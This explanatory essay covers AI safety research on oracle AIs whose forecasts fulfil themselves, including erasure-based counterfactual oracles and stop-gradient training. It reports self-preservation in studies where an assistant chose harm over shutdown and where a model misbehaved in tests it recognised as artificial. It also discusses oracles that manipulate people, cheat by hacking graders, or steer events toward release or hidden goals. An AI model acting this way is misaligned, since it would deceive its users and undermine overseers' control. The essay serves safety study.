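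Byrnes hoped this would rule out manipulation, deception and any attempt by the oracle to keep itself running. He still saw some danger in the answers, since cancer might disappear in a scenario because a plague has killed everyone, or the description might leave out a treatment's fatal side effect. He would reject scenarios with tiny probabilities and ask follow-up questions about the rest, trusting the answers to be honest even if imperfect.

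A commenter agreed that an oracle like this would probably be safe but said that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a system trained to predict well may learn that it affects the world. The commenter expected this of two of Byrnes's own examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and a system modelled on the human brain. Another commenter pointed out that people might shut down some forecasting projects and copy others. The surviving oracles could then have habits that helped them survive, even if none of them knew that they existed.

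Byrnes softened his position two weeks later. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he called the lack of a self-model "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also worried that lacking one could make the oracle worse at its job, since knowing how it came to believe something is useful.

Byrnes's first post had already identified a problem with asking the oracle a second question. After the oracle finds a cure for cancer, the newspapers are full of stories about it. If someone then asks how Alzheimer's disease might be cured, the oracle may answer that the scientists in Mexico will get a treatment from their famous oracle. It then has to predict what that oracle will tell them, without knowing that it is that oracle. Byrnes saw that this would be dangerous if it believed that the oracle in Mexico manipulated people. He thought it extremely unlikely to believe this, because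 nothing would lead it to make such a specific error.

### The metal box on the desk

Bunthut, a commenter on Maxwell's post about dualist predictors, won Maxwell's prize and was paid $110. His story starts with a belief much like the one Byrnes dismissed.

Suppose a predictor believes that the metal box on your desk always gives a self-fulfilling answer and, if there are several, chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in AI safety of a goal that no person would share. You ask the predictor how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years.

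Some made-up figures help in following its reasoning. If the box gives the records at least a 50% chance, you keep backing them up, and they have a 90% chance. If it gives them less, you neglect them and keep everything on paper, and their chance falls to 20%. The predictor reasons as follows:

1. Whether the records survive depends on how well you look after them.
2. How well you look after them depends on what the box tells you.
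3. The box always gives a self-fulfilling answer, so it will say 20% or 90%.
4. An answer of 20% makes you use more paper, and so more paperclips, so the box will say 20%.
5. You will then neglect the records, so their chance of surviving is 20%.

The predictor answers 20%. Because the predictor is the metal box, the box has now given the answer the predictor expected. You neglect your records, and the forecast is correct. The predictor's belief about the box is also correct, and the predictor has one more piece of evidence for it.

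The predictor has described the box as something that chooses answers leading to paperclips, and the description makes the box behave that way, even though the predictor has no goal of making paperclips. The predictor also avoids the endless regress that Maxwell had described, because it never simulates itself in detail. In Bunthut's words, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple", so a one-line description is enough and stays accurate.

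Other beliefs about the box would sustain themselves equally well.

| Belief about the box | What the predictor expects the box to say | What the predictor answers | Does the answer fit the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the self-fulfilling answer with the most paperclips | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| It gives the self-fulfilling answer with the fewest paperclips | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| It always says 50% | 50% | 90% | No |

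The last belief fails because a predictor that predicts you will hear 50% also predicts that you will look after the records. It therefore answers 90%, which contradicts its prediction that you would hear 50%. A belief about the box can last only if the answers it predicts would come true, but this condition is compatible with almost any goal.

The predictor also has to be very sure of its belief. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the box favours paperclips and a 40% chance that it avoids them, it gives the records a 48% chance of surviving, which fits neither possibility. If it is 99% sure that the box favours paperclips, it answers 20.7%, which is probably close enough to 20% for the belief to persist.

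Bunthut doesn't explain how the predictor became so sure, and a belief about paperclips probably wouldn't arise by itself. A milder belief might, such as the one in Maxwell's example, that a machine's gloomy forecasts come true. Combined with the records, that belief leads to the same answer of 20%.

Language models pick up descriptions of themselves from their training and instructions, and these can change what they do. The paper "The Artificial Self" describes a test in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the assistant's identity in the instructions affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test of its ethics as artificial and sometimes behaved badly anyway. Its behaviour depended heavily on whether it treated the situation as, for example,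 a trap or a puzzle.

These results support the part of the story in which a machine's beliefs about itself or its situation shape its behaviour. They don't measure how accurately a model can forecast its own answers, but they suggest one reason this might be hard. Unlike the metal box, a model whose behaviour changes so much with its instructions would be difficult to sum up in one line.

### The Important Person and machine B

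Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, gives three more ways a predictor could arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself. The first requires only that the predictor believe there is a superpredictor, a forecaster (itself or another) that is almost always right.

Maxwell explains this with two machines. Machine A has information about machine B's excellent record and about an Important Person who will soon ask B for a forecast and base a major decision on it. A predicts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible.

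A story in which B gets its forecast wrong is implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match what happens in the story. But the Important Person then hears a different forecast and makes a different decision, so A has to revise the rest of the story. A stops revising once B's forecast comes true after the Important Person hears it.

While writing this out, Maxwell came to doubt that it was certain to happen, because fixing one part of the story may spoil another. Suppose a health minister asks B what percentage of hospital beds will be full next winter. The higher the forecast, the more the minister spends on prevention, so the forecast and the actual percentage always add up to 150. In A's first draft, B forecasts 60%, and 90% of the beds fill up. That follows from the minister's decision, but B's forecast is wrong by 30 points.

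If A changes B's forecast to 90%, the forecast matches the story's outcome. But a minister who heard 90% would have spent enough to bring the figure down to 60%, so the story's outcome is now 30 points too high. The change has not made the story more consistent, and if A changes one part at a time, it may cycle without ever reaching a consistent story. The only fully consistent story has 75% in both places, and A can find it by changing both at once. Maxwell answered his own doubt in a similar way. A self-fulfilling forecast will be among the most plausible stories, so a good search will tend to find one.

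He also described a non-circular search. A could keep a million drafts, each with a different answer from B, and discard those in which B turned out to be wrong. For the startup founder's company, only the drafts with forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would remain.

These drafts affect events only if someone acts on A's answer. If A expects B to give the founder a 10% chance and B publishes 90%, A has simply made a mistake. The danger is greater if the founder also reads A's forecast, or if B is A under another name, as with the metal box.

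Maxwell compared the story to a reasoning error in Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019). Engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it papers about whatever it names. Papers about pyrite tend to be baffling, while papers about hematite tend to be clear. If the system rates pyrite as the more likely answer, it should name pyrite and predict baffling papers. But if it rates whole stories by plausibility, it may name hematite because clear papers would follow.

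A commenter pointed out that this is illogical, and that a system with consistent probabilities could avoid it by choosing each answer with the probability it assigned to that answer. Byrnes agreed with the logic but still worried that practical systems would take shortcuts, as people do, and sometimes choose an answer for its consequences.

### Simulations inside simulations

Maxwell's second route starts with a machine that simulates itself in detail, so that each simulation contains another, endlessly. If the machine crashes when it runs out of computing power, the outermost one may well crash first and give no answer. But if it underestimates its own power, it simulates a weaker machine, which makes the same mistake and simulates an even weaker one. The crash may then happen near the innermost simulation instead.

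The machine just above the crash forecasts a world in which the oracle has published nothing. Each machine above that one forecasts a world in which people have read the forecast from the level below. In the toy economy, the lowest level gives 6, the company's profit without a forecast, and the tenth gives 10.45, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. For the jamming road, the levels alternate between 0.9 and 0.2, so the machine's answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

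This route depends on a rather unlikely combination of mistakes, and the simulations would take a lot of computing power. If each machine had half the computing power of the one above it, the lowest of the ten would have about a five-hundredth as much as the top one. Its forecast could be poor, although in the toy economy each step up removes 40% of an earlier error.

In the third route, operators keep asking the same question until the answers settle. This produces the same series of figures without any simulations.

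Two machines could also steer events together through self-fulfilling forecasts if each received the other's latest forecast and predicted how people would react to it. Neither would need any information about itself or the effects of its own forecasts.

### Leaving the forecasters out of the question

In his first post, Byrnes had suggested guarding against this by asking how a group with no access to any AI oracle might cure Alzheimer's. In his next post, he proposed asking only about worlds without any AI as capable as a person. He expected that the oracle would then also describe a cure that people might plausibly look for. A very capable machine with alien motives might instead choose one that was impractical or that exploited a loophole in the word "cure".

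Maxwell likewise proposed asking what would happen if people ignored the predictor's forecasts and took no action, and perhaps ignored every other superpredictor too. If the result looked bad, people could then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. A commenter suggested combining such questions with a system that doesn't model itself or its past forecasts, and the reply was "Could work."

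Suppose your records would have a 60% chance of surviving if you ignored the box. The predictor then has to answer 60%, regardless of its beliefs about the box and paperclips. If you act on the answer, you will look after the records and their chance will rise to 90%. The 60% is still correct, because you asked about the case where you ignore the box.

The question has to exclude every forecaster that matters, which may be difficult. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictors of the world that people can steer by choosing what to have them predict. It warns of potentially fatal problems when such a model predicts the output of other AI systems, which may happen without its users knowing. For example, a model asked to write a scientific paper from 2035 might predict one written by an AI.

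The predictor may also have to assume a reason why people are ignoring an excellent forecaster. If it rates a war or a long power cut as the most likely reason, it will forecast the effects of that too.

Byrnes later came to think that keeping a predictor ignorant of its influence could cause trouble. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he imagines people secretly watching a system's expectations about share prices. They buy shares when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall, because they don't like betting on falls. Its forecasts of rises nearly always come true while its forecasts of falls often fail, so it gradually stops forecasting falls.

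He thought the drift was probably dangerous, though every catastrophe he could immediately think of sounded far-fetched. One of his solutions is to tell the system what people learned from it, so that it can work out why the prices rose. But a system that understands why its forecasts come true also has the knowledge needed to choose among self-fulfilling ones.

By then he also regretted using the term "self-awareness". He had wanted to rule out a machine that carries out some of its internal steps because of their expected effects on the outside world. A machine could know a great deal about itself without doing that.

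### Will X happen if I do Y now?

Bunthut doubted that asking about a particular action would always help. Suppose you ask whether your records will survive if you buy a fireproof safe. The predictor bases its forecast on the circumstances in which you would buy one. If you would mostly buy it because of something the metal box had told you, the purchase is a sign that the box is steering you towards paperclips. The predictor may therefore forecast that the records will be lost anyway.

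He suggested asking only questions of the form "Will X happen if I do Y now?", where you act on the answer before you can receive any new information. The last question you ever ask the box then has only one correct answer, because no later forecast can change what you do. If buying the safe today would give the records an 85% chance, the correct answer is 85%. The answer to the question before that may depend on what you will ask and do afterwards, but the last answer is already settled, so that question also has only one correct answer. The same reasoning applies to each earlier question, back to the first.

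The method suits a single decision, such as buying a safe, better than a long project. Looking after records for 100 years involves many decisions, and the argument works only if every later question follows the same rule. The answer must also affect events only through your choice of action. When the startup founder asks whether her company will succeed if she hires an engineer today, her investors may still see the answer and withdraw their money.

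Bunthut himself pointed out that the method fails when several people act on forecasts from their own machines. Even if you buy the safe immediately, a forecast someone else receives next week could cause the company storing your backups to close. He suspected that people could solve this only by coordinating, which would be especially hard for rival laboratories that each had an oracle.

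## Simulated oracles that drift to a self-fulfilling answer by learning

The metal box and Maxwell's machine A reach self-fulfilling forecasts by reasoning about forecasters. A program too simple to reason can also reach them by learning from outcomes that its own forecasts have affected. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong simulated several such programs on the same made-up problem.

### A curve with two true forecasts

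In each round, the oracle names a number from −5 to 5. The outcome depends partly on that number and partly on chance, and the oracle's penalty is the square of its error. In Armstrong's published formula, the average outcome for a forecast *x* is 2*x* + 2 when *x* is at most −1, *x* + 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1, and −*x*²/2 + 19*x*/6 − 2/3 when *x* is above 1. The standard deviation of the noise is 0 when *x* is at most −2.5, 1 when *x* is above −2.5 and up to 1, and *x* when *x* is above 1.

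In the table, the expected penalty is the square of the average miss plus the square of the noise. The two forecasts that come true on average are in bold.

| Forecast | Average outcome | Noise | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **−2** | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Armstrong made one exception to the formula by giving the answer 2.5 a perfect score every time. This represents cheating, such as hacking the test or tricking the people who run it. Among the other answers, the lowest penalty is 0.25, for a forecast that is always wrong by 0.5.

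### An oracle that averages what it has seen

Armstrong's "deluded" oracle starts with a random forecast, then publishes the average of all outcomes so far, without accounting for its own effect on them. He ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds each. In 69.3% of the runs it ended at 4, with a penalty of 16. In the rest it hit the lower limit of −5 and stayed there, with a penalty of 9.

The other true forecast, −2, separates the starting points that lead down from those that lead up. Near −2, the outcome lies twice as far from −2 as the forecast does. If the oracle starts at −2.2 and there is no noise, the outcome is −2.4, which becomes the next forecast. That forecast leads to an outcome of −2.8, so the average of the two outcomes is −2.6, and the forecast keeps falling by 0.2 a round until it reaches −5. If the oracle starts at −1.8, the forecast climbs instead. Of the possible starting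 points, 70% lie above −2, which is close to Armstrong's 69.3%, although noise in the first few outcomes pushes some runs across −2.

The slide to −5 resembles the perverse donor's slide to £0, but it ends in a wrong forecast. The donation couldn't fall below £0, so the forecast of £0 came true. In the simulation, only the forecast has a lower limit. The outcome falls to −8, so the oracle ends up wrong by 3 in every round.

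Armstrong notes that the oracle did better while it was still learning than after it had settled. He concludes that an oracle that isn't programmed to allow for self-fulfilling forecasts can behave strangely and make very large errors. But the runs that ended at 4 failed differently from those stuck at −5. A forecast of 4 is right on average, and its whole penalty comes from noise. Oesterheld and colleagues would count it as honest, unlike −2.5, which has a much lower penalty but never comes true.

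Machine learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the points where repeated retraining settles lie close to those with the lowest penalty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this guarantee can be too loose to be informative, and that retraining can even settle on the point with the highest penalty.

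In one version of their example, a forecast of *x* leads to an outcome of 0.75*x*, and the penalty is half the squared error minus half the squared outcome. Retraining shrinks the forecast by a quarter each time, so it converges to 0. That forecast is perfectly accurate, but any other would have a lower penalty because it would produce a larger outcome. The example shows that retraining ignores whatever the penalty rewards in the outcome itself. In Armstrong's simulation, which grades only accuracy, it ignores the noise.

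Armstrong adds in a footnote that if his curve had fallen more steeply at 4, the oracle would have failed to settle there and behaved chaotically. This is true of an oracle that copies the latest outcome, but not generally of one that averages all past outcomes. Suppose that near 4 the outcome falls by 2 for every point the forecast rises, and ignore the noise. An oracle that copies the latest outcome and starts by publishing 5 gets an outcome of 2, then publishes 2 and gets 8. It can't forecast more than 5, so it publishes 5 again and alternates between 5 and 2 forever. The averaging oracle publishes 5, then 2, then 5 (the average of 2 and 8), then 4 (the average of 2, 8 and 2), and stays at 4. With noise, a large early swing could still push its forecast below −2.

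The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which repeated retraining on the latest data settles on a single point. For forecasts graded by squared error, the main condition is that changing the forecast by 1 always moves the outcome by less than 1. Without such conditions, retraining isn't guaranteed to settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining that also uses data from earlier rounds settles in a wider class of cases.

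### Oracles that try out their answers

Armstrong's second oracle can give only 11 answers, the whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 rounds trying each in turn, then sticks with whichever has had the lowest average penalty. It chose −2 in 50.3% of the runs and −3 in the other 49.7%.

The split is nearly even because, on this curve, the true forecast of −2 and the false forecast of −3 both have an expected penalty of 1. A forecast of −3 always leads to −4, so its penalty is exactly 1 every time. The oracle tries −2 about 91 times, and prefers it if the noise in those rounds is slightly smaller than usual. In about half the runs, therefore, the oracle ends up publishing a forecast that is always wrong, even though it knows from experience how each answer turns out.

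The third oracle works in the same way but has 101 answers, in steps of 0.1. It learns that −2.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 and that the planted answer, 2.5, gives no loss. It then publishes 2.5 for the rest of the run.

The short list of whole numbers was meant to prevent cheating, and it worked only because the planted perfect answer, 2.5, was not on it. If Armstrong had planted that answer at random among the 101, it would have landed on a whole number about one time in nine, and the second oracle would have found it too. A short list is less likely to include a dangerous answer, but people still have to check what is on it. Armstrong's fourth oracle gained no advantage from the planted answer because it learns only from rounds where its answer was hidden.

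### A forecast that loses ground when it fails

In a comment on Maxwell's post about dualist predictors, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that drifts towards a self-fulfilling forecast without trying out its answers or comparing their scores.

She began by asking how a predictor should report a forecast of something as long as the next American president's inaugural address. It can't list the probability of every possible speech. It could name the most likely speech, but that might be very untypical, since every individual speech is extremely unlikely. She thought it most sensible for the predictor to draw one speech at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. This creates a feedback loop, because the higher the probability the predictor gives a self-fulfilling forecast, the more often it publishes that forecast, and each publication produces more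 evidence in the forecast's favour.

Her model has two possible outcomes, A and B. If the predictor forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time. If it forecasts B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts on the outcome. It assumes that A happens with some fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from past outcomes, and forecasts A that often.

Suppose the predictor starts by forecasting A half the time. In 1,000 rounds, it forecasts A 500 times and A happens 495 times, so after refitting its estimate to those rounds, it will forecast A 49.5% of the time. After the next batch, the figure is about 49%. Each refit removes 1% of A's remaining share, so the share halves about every 69 refits and tends to zero. Kosoy's sketch of a proof uses the same step. If the predictor settled on forecasting B with any frequency *f* below 1, B would happen with frequency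 *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*), which is higher than *f*, so the predictor couldn't have settled there.

The figure of 69 refits applies only if the predictor discards its old data each time. Kosoy's own predictor learns from the whole record, so it drifts much more slowly. Each new outcome changes the average less than the one before, and after *n* rounds A's share is roughly proportional to *n* to the power −0.01. Between round 100 and round 1,000,000, it falls by only about 9%. It would halve only after the number of rounds had grown by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Her claim about the limit still holds, but at a failure rate of 1%, no real predictor that keeps all its data would get close to that limit. If forecasts of A failed 10% of the time, the share would halve after the number of rounds had grown by a factor of about 1,000.

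The drift also stops short of always forecasting B if forecasts of B sometimes fail. Suppose forecasts of A fail 1% of the time and forecasts of B fail 0.5% of the time, and that whenever either fails, the other outcome happens. Kosoy's predictor then settles at one third A and two thirds B, where the failures in each direction balance. An oracle that maximised its accuracy would always forecast B. Kosoy's predictor favours B only in proportion to how much less often its forecasts fail, because it copies frequencies and doesn't maximise its score.

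Kosoy also raised a more speculative danger. A very powerful predictor might consider hypotheses that describe intelligent agents with aims. Such an agent could forecast correctly until the predictor relied on it, then make a forecast chosen for its irreversible effects on the world. The predictor would give the hypothesis less weight if that forecast turned out false, though perhaps too late, and even more weight if the forecast fulfilled itself. The arithmetic of A and B is not evidence for this possibility, which depends on what a far larger predictor would contain.

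### The claim that its author withdrew

The post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that ordinary training would make a predictor choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. In its example, a predictor watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns to forecast what it will see. Two staff members, Alice and Bob, distrust each other, and Bob checks the forecasts to see what Alice will do. If the predictor forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him on an important issue, he makes peace and she supports him. The post claimed that the predictor would favour whichever future was simpler to predict.

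The author later added a note at the top saying that the argument was wrong. Suppose the predictor gives forecast A 70% of the time and forecast B 30% of the time, and each comes true whenever it is published. The outcomes then match the predictor's probabilities, so training does not push it to change the split, even if B is easier to predict in detail. If the predictor describes the quarrel well but the reconciliation poorly, training will improve its descriptions of the reconciliation without making it forecast reconciliation less often.

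This agrees with Kosoy's result. In both cases, the new share of A is the old share multiplied by the rate at which forecasts of A come true, plus whatever A gains when forecasts of B fail. With Kosoy's 99% rate for A, a share of 70% falls to 69.3%. If both forecasts always come true, it stays at 70%. Her drift comes entirely from A's 1% failure rate. If Bob were sometimes too suspicious to believe a forecast of Alice's support, while a forecast of her denunciation never failed, the predictor would gradually forecast more quarrels because those forecasts more reliably made themselves true, no matter how hard the quarrels were to describe.

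The author allowed that the 70% might drift, probably upwards. With limited data, it would drift. If each refit used only 100 new outcomes, 74 of them might be A by luck, and the predictor would then forecast A 74% of the time, with nothing to return it to 70%. Averaged over many such predictors, A's share stays at 70%, but each predictor drifts until it forecasts only A or only B, typically after a hundred or so refits. About 70% of them end up forecasting only A, so chance alone can turn a mixture into a single self-fulfilling forecast. The author also expected a predictor's built-in preference for simple patterns to give simpler futures more weight.

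Commenters on the post discussed which training methods would make the original claim true. One argued that random search, in which engineers test many random models and keep the best performer, would select a model that favoured the easier forecast. Gradient training need not do so, because it only improves the predictions a model is already making. Suppose one model always forecasts a quarrel and gets 90% of the details right, while another always forecasts peace and gets 60% right. Engineers who compared the two would keep the first, but gradient training that started from the second would make its forecasts of peace more accurate. The post's author agreed about random search and said that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

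Another commenter backed this up with a procedure that repeatedly simulates the world under its current answer, then moves that answer 1% of the way towards what the simulations support. In the commenter's example, the procedure settled on a self-fulfilling answer with a worse expected score than another available one.

### Training that treats the outcome as fixed

Changing a published forecast can reduce its error by bringing the forecast closer to the outcome or by influencing the outcome to be closer to the forecast. Engineers can limit training to the first kind of correction with a stop-gradient, an instruction in machine learning software that makes training treat a chosen quantity, here the outcome, as a constant.

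On Armstrong's curve, a forecast of 2 leads to an average outcome of about 3.67. Training with a stop-gradient raises the forecast because the outcome was higher, and keeps raising it until the forecast reaches 4. Training that counted every effect of the forecast would lower it to 1, because lower forecasts bring less noise. The expected penalty would be 2 there, compared with 16 at a forecast of 4, but the forecast would be wrong because the average outcome would be 2.

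Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* explains why the first kind of training favours true forecasts. With a proper scoring rule, training corrects the forecast towards the probability that the forecast has just produced. Under the quadratic rule, each correction is proportional to the gap between the forecast and that probability, so it is zero only when the forecast is self-fulfilling.

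Oesterheld and colleagues proved that training of this kind settles on a given self-fulfilling forecast if it starts close enough and people react weakly enough to small changes around it. They warn that learning may not settle at all, and that a model trained this way may optimise for something else on new questions. Treutlein and Hudson also analysed an oracle trained on its average past penalty, much like Armstrong's deluded one, and found that if it settles anywhere, it settles on a self-fulfilling forecast. The runs that ended at 4 fit this result. The result doesn't cover the runs stuck at −5, because Treutlein and Hudson's oracle forecasts probabilities. A probability can't fall below zero, so if training pushes that oracle's forecast down to zero and holds it there, the forecast is true.

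An oracle trained with a stop-gradient can therefore still reach a self-fulfilling forecast, but it has no incentive to choose one for its effects. The starting point and the details of training determine which one it reaches. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer, particularly if the only self-fulfilling forecast is harmless, or if there are several and most are harmless. But the oracle can still reach a harmful one. For the startup founder's company, every starting forecast below 80% leads to 10%, so an oracle that started at random would end up there four times out of five. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would forecast only things they can't influence.

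Prediction markets can have a similar effect without any special software. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the public forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money. A small trader can hardly move the average, so they score well by treating the outcome as given and forecasting it accurately. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to self-fulfilling. A rich trader could still gain by publishing a false forecast that shifted events.

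### How selection brings the incentive back

Engineers can undo a stop-gradient without meaning to. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that makes a system repeat whatever scored well. A forecast that scored well because it changed the outcome earns the same reward as one that was well informed. Trying answers at random and learning each one's average score has the same effect, which is how Armstrong's second and third oracles came to give answers with little noise.

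The incentive can also return when engineers train a model many times with different settings and keep the version with the best total score, as it did when the firm kept whichever forecaster had the best record with customers.

Suppose engineers ran Armstrong's deluded oracle ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest final penalty. At the rates he observed, there is a 97% chance that at least one run would get stuck at −5. If one did, the engineers would keep it, because its penalty is 9 and the others' is 16. They would then have a forecast that is wrong by 3 every time instead of one that is right on average.

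## The oracle whose answers are hidden, and two laboratories that each own one

A forecast that nobody reads can't influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke used this fact to design the counterfactual oracle, which learns to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It is the usual reply to all the stories so far.

### How erasure works

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the machine. It may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it and so bring it the highest reward. Engineers could make it safe by switching it off before anyone read any of its answers, but it would then have no reason to give useful ones. Their design hides only a few answers:

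1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer. A random draw then decides whether to hide it, say one time in a hundred.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

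Hiding an answer is called an erasure. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody sees, so it gains nothing from an answer that persuades people to release it. It does best by answering as if an erasure were certain. If *F* is the quantity being predicted and *E* is the erasure, its best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

This works only if the outcome doesn't depend on the hidden answer. If the oracle writes 5 and the draw hides it, events must unfold just as they would have if it had written 500. In symbols, 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*) for every answer *o*, so the response curve is flat. The condition fails if a technician peeks at the hidden answers. The design also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic grader.

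Training an oracle on some questions takes extra work. It can learn to predict whether a medical treatment will succeed only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. A hospital that would try the treatment only after seeing a favourable answer couldn't train the oracle this way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on their toy economy, using 26 companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody heard a forecast. The network learned only from hidden answers, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published answers did not fall to zero, because a company's profit rises by 30% when the network publishes what the company would have earned without a forecast. For a perfectly trained network, the squared error of the published forecasts averages about 19 across the 26 companies.

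### What the answer means

Armstrong's fourth simulated oracle faced the same response curve as the other three. In each round there was a 10% chance that the program would publish 0 in place of the oracle's answer. The oracle averaged the outcomes from those rounds only and settled on 1, the average outcome when the published answer is 0. The deluded oracle also averaged outcomes and ended up at 4 or −5, but the method works here because the oracle's answers don't affect the outcomes it learns from. After 1,000 rounds it has about 100 such outcomes, enough to bring its answer to within about 0.1 of the right figure.

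In the other 90% of rounds, people see the oracle's answer of 1, and the average outcome is 2. The answer estimates what would have happened if it had been erased, so readers who take it as a forecast of what will happen are wrong by 1 on average.

The gap between that estimate and a forecast that allows for publication measures how much the second forecast would move events, as it did for the donors. But readers can be easy to influence even when the gap is zero. In the first stock market example, the silent forecast and the self-fulfilling one were both +2%, yet a forecast of −10% would have brought the market down by 8.8%.

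Erasure also allows a check that doesn't depend on the oracle's own estimates. A random draw picks which answers to hide, so engineers can compare outcomes after hidden and published answers, as in a randomised trial. If companies earn 6 after a hidden answer and 7.8 after a published one, the influence is 1.8.

The comparison needs many similar questions. A firm that asked one question a month and hid one answer in a hundred would wait more than eight years, on average, for its first hidden answer. Rubi and Johannes warn that training this way can be slow and expensive, and discards useful information from all the published answers.

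### When users ask again

People who don't get an answer will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle would then learn from a world in which people had read one of its answers on the subject. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

Suppose that in the toy economy the draw hides one answer in a hundred, and staff always ask once more after an erasure. In 99% of those cases they get an answer and publish it, so the outcome that trains the oracle is almost always one that its forecast has influenced. Instead of forecasting 6, the oracle then settles on about 10.4, almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. If staff ask again only half the time, it settles on about 7.3.

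A rule against repeating a question wouldn't be enough, because the answers to different questions are connected. Staff who can't get a forecast of semiconductor prices might ask about a chip maker's profits and work out the prices from those. To keep the training data clean, they would have to do without the oracle's help on the whole subject until the outcome was known, which would be hardest when the question mattered most.

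### Two laboratories and the price of semiconductors

In "Underspecification of Oracle AI", Rubi and Johannes tell a story in which OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it once about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer, but knows that people will read the other oracle's answer.

In a made-up example, chip prices would rise 4% next year if nobody published a forecast. When buyers see forecasts, they stock up according to the average of the forecasts, and prices rise by 2% plus 0.8 times that average. If OpenAI's oracle forecasts 4%, DeepMind's oracle predicts that buyers will act on that figure, so it forecasts 5.2%. OpenAI's oracle then raises its forecast to 6.2%, and DeepMind's responds with 6.9%. The forecasts settle at 10%, where each oracle predicts that buyers who see the other's 10% will push prices up by 10%. The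 laboratories don't need to publish any of the earlier figures if each oracle can predict the other well enough.

When both laboratories publish 10%, prices rise 10%. Each oracle has ignored its own influence, as its designers intended, yet together they have reached a self-fulfilling forecast well above the 4% rise that would have occurred if neither had published. If forecasts of a boom and of a slump would each have come true, the oracles could have settled on either without anyone choosing it. The cause is much the same as in Maxwell's story of machine A, which believed in a superpredictor.

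Rubi and Johannes conclude that the two oracles can settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts. With my figures for the market, that holds only because buyers react as strongly to one forecast of 10% as to two.

Suppose instead that every forecast adds separately to demand. Together, the laboratories add 0.8 points to the rise for each point they forecast, and each laboratory contributes an equal share. A hidden forecast adds nothing. The only self-fulfilling forecast is then 20%.

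| Laboratories | Each oracle's forecast | Actual rise in prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The forecasts are still wrong by 2.6 points with two laboratories, but with a hundred, hiding one answer makes hardly any difference and the forecasts are almost self-fulfilling. Rubi and Johannes likewise argue that a large group of oracles loses little influence when one member gives no answer.

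The laboratories could avoid this by training only on questions where both answers were hidden. If each independently hid one answer in a hundred, that would happen about once in 10,000 questions. Using a single random draw to hide both answers would keep the rate at one in a hundred, but the rival companies would have to agree to it, and so would anyone else whose forecasts chip buyers read.

The problem can arise with only one oracle. Suppose engineers have an oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist, and someone brings it an important question. The question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's opinion, so the oracle predicts that they would build another and ask that one instead. The second oracle would also assume that it didn't exist and predict a third. The answers pass back up the chain, each taking the previous one into account, until they reach a self-fulfilling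 forecast, which the original oracle publishes.

### Ignoring every consequence

Rubi and Johannes would prefer a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores the effects of its forecasts. A counterfactual oracle isn't necessarily consequence-blind. They compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight and may pick the answer that will impress their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world. An oracle that tried to maximize its total score might likewise distort its account of a hypothetical world so that people would bring it easier questions later.

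Consequence-blindness is attractive because an oracle that doesn't push towards any future doesn't need to be told which one is better. But forecasts have many kinds of effect. Hubinger and colleagues list readers' reactions, other AIs' predictions about the forecast, and changes in what people ask next. An oracle might also treat its own answer as evidence of how near-copies of itself are answering similar questions. It could then favour a forecast that would come true if they all gave it, even without any contact between them.

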